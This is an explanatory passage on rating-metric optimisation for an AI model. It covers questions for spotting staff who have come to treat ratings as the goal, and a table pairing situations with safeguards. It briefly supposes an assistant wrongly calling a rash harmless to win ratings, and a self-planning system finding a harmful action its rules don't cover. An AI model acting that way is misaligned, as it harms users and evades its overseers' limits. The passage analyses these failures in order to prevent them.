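The company could look for value capture among its staff by asking questions like these:

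- Can they describe a user who gave a 5 and was worse off? People who still have the target in mind can usually think of one.
- When the ratings and a doctor's judgement disagree, do they investigate both, or only look for what is wrong with the doctor's judgement?
- Would they be pleased if ratings rose because someone had changed the survey's default answer from 3 to 5?
- If the survey broke for a month, would they still have a way to argue about which version of the assistant was better?

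None of these is a precise test, and staff who know the right answers can give them without meaning them. How they act when a change would help users but lower the rating is better evidence than their answers.

### Matching the option to the situation

The company can treat different kinds of conversation differently. For rashes, it could stop training when referrals fall, let doctors overrule the ratings, and forbid the assistant from calling a rash harmless when a doctor should see it. For job offers, the assistant could ask what the user wants from a job before recommending anything. In the case of the man and his brother, the assistant could help the man think through both options and leave the decision to him, and the company could keep his rating out of the training data.

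| Situation | Option | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows up quickly, and people agree that it is harm | Stop early and restore the best copy | The harm is rare and hidden in an average |
| Ordinary behaviour is known to be fairly safe | Choose at random from a generous top fraction | The estimate of ordinary harm is too low |
| Several measures go wrong for different reasons | Require good scores on all of them | The measures share a mistake nobody has noticed |
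| The user knows what they want and the system doesn't | Ask | The question influences the answer |
| People can judge cases but can't write a rule | State the aim in evaluative words and train on careful judgements | The system learns the judges' mistakes |
| Neither option is better, and they aren't equal | Leave the choice to the person | The system favours one option in how it describes them |
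| The system makes its own plans and could do serious damage | Rule out certain actions and restrict what it is able to do | It finds a harmful action that the rules don't cover |
| Serious harm is possible and nobody could detect it in time | Don't optimise the measure | Ordinary behaviour was already harmful |
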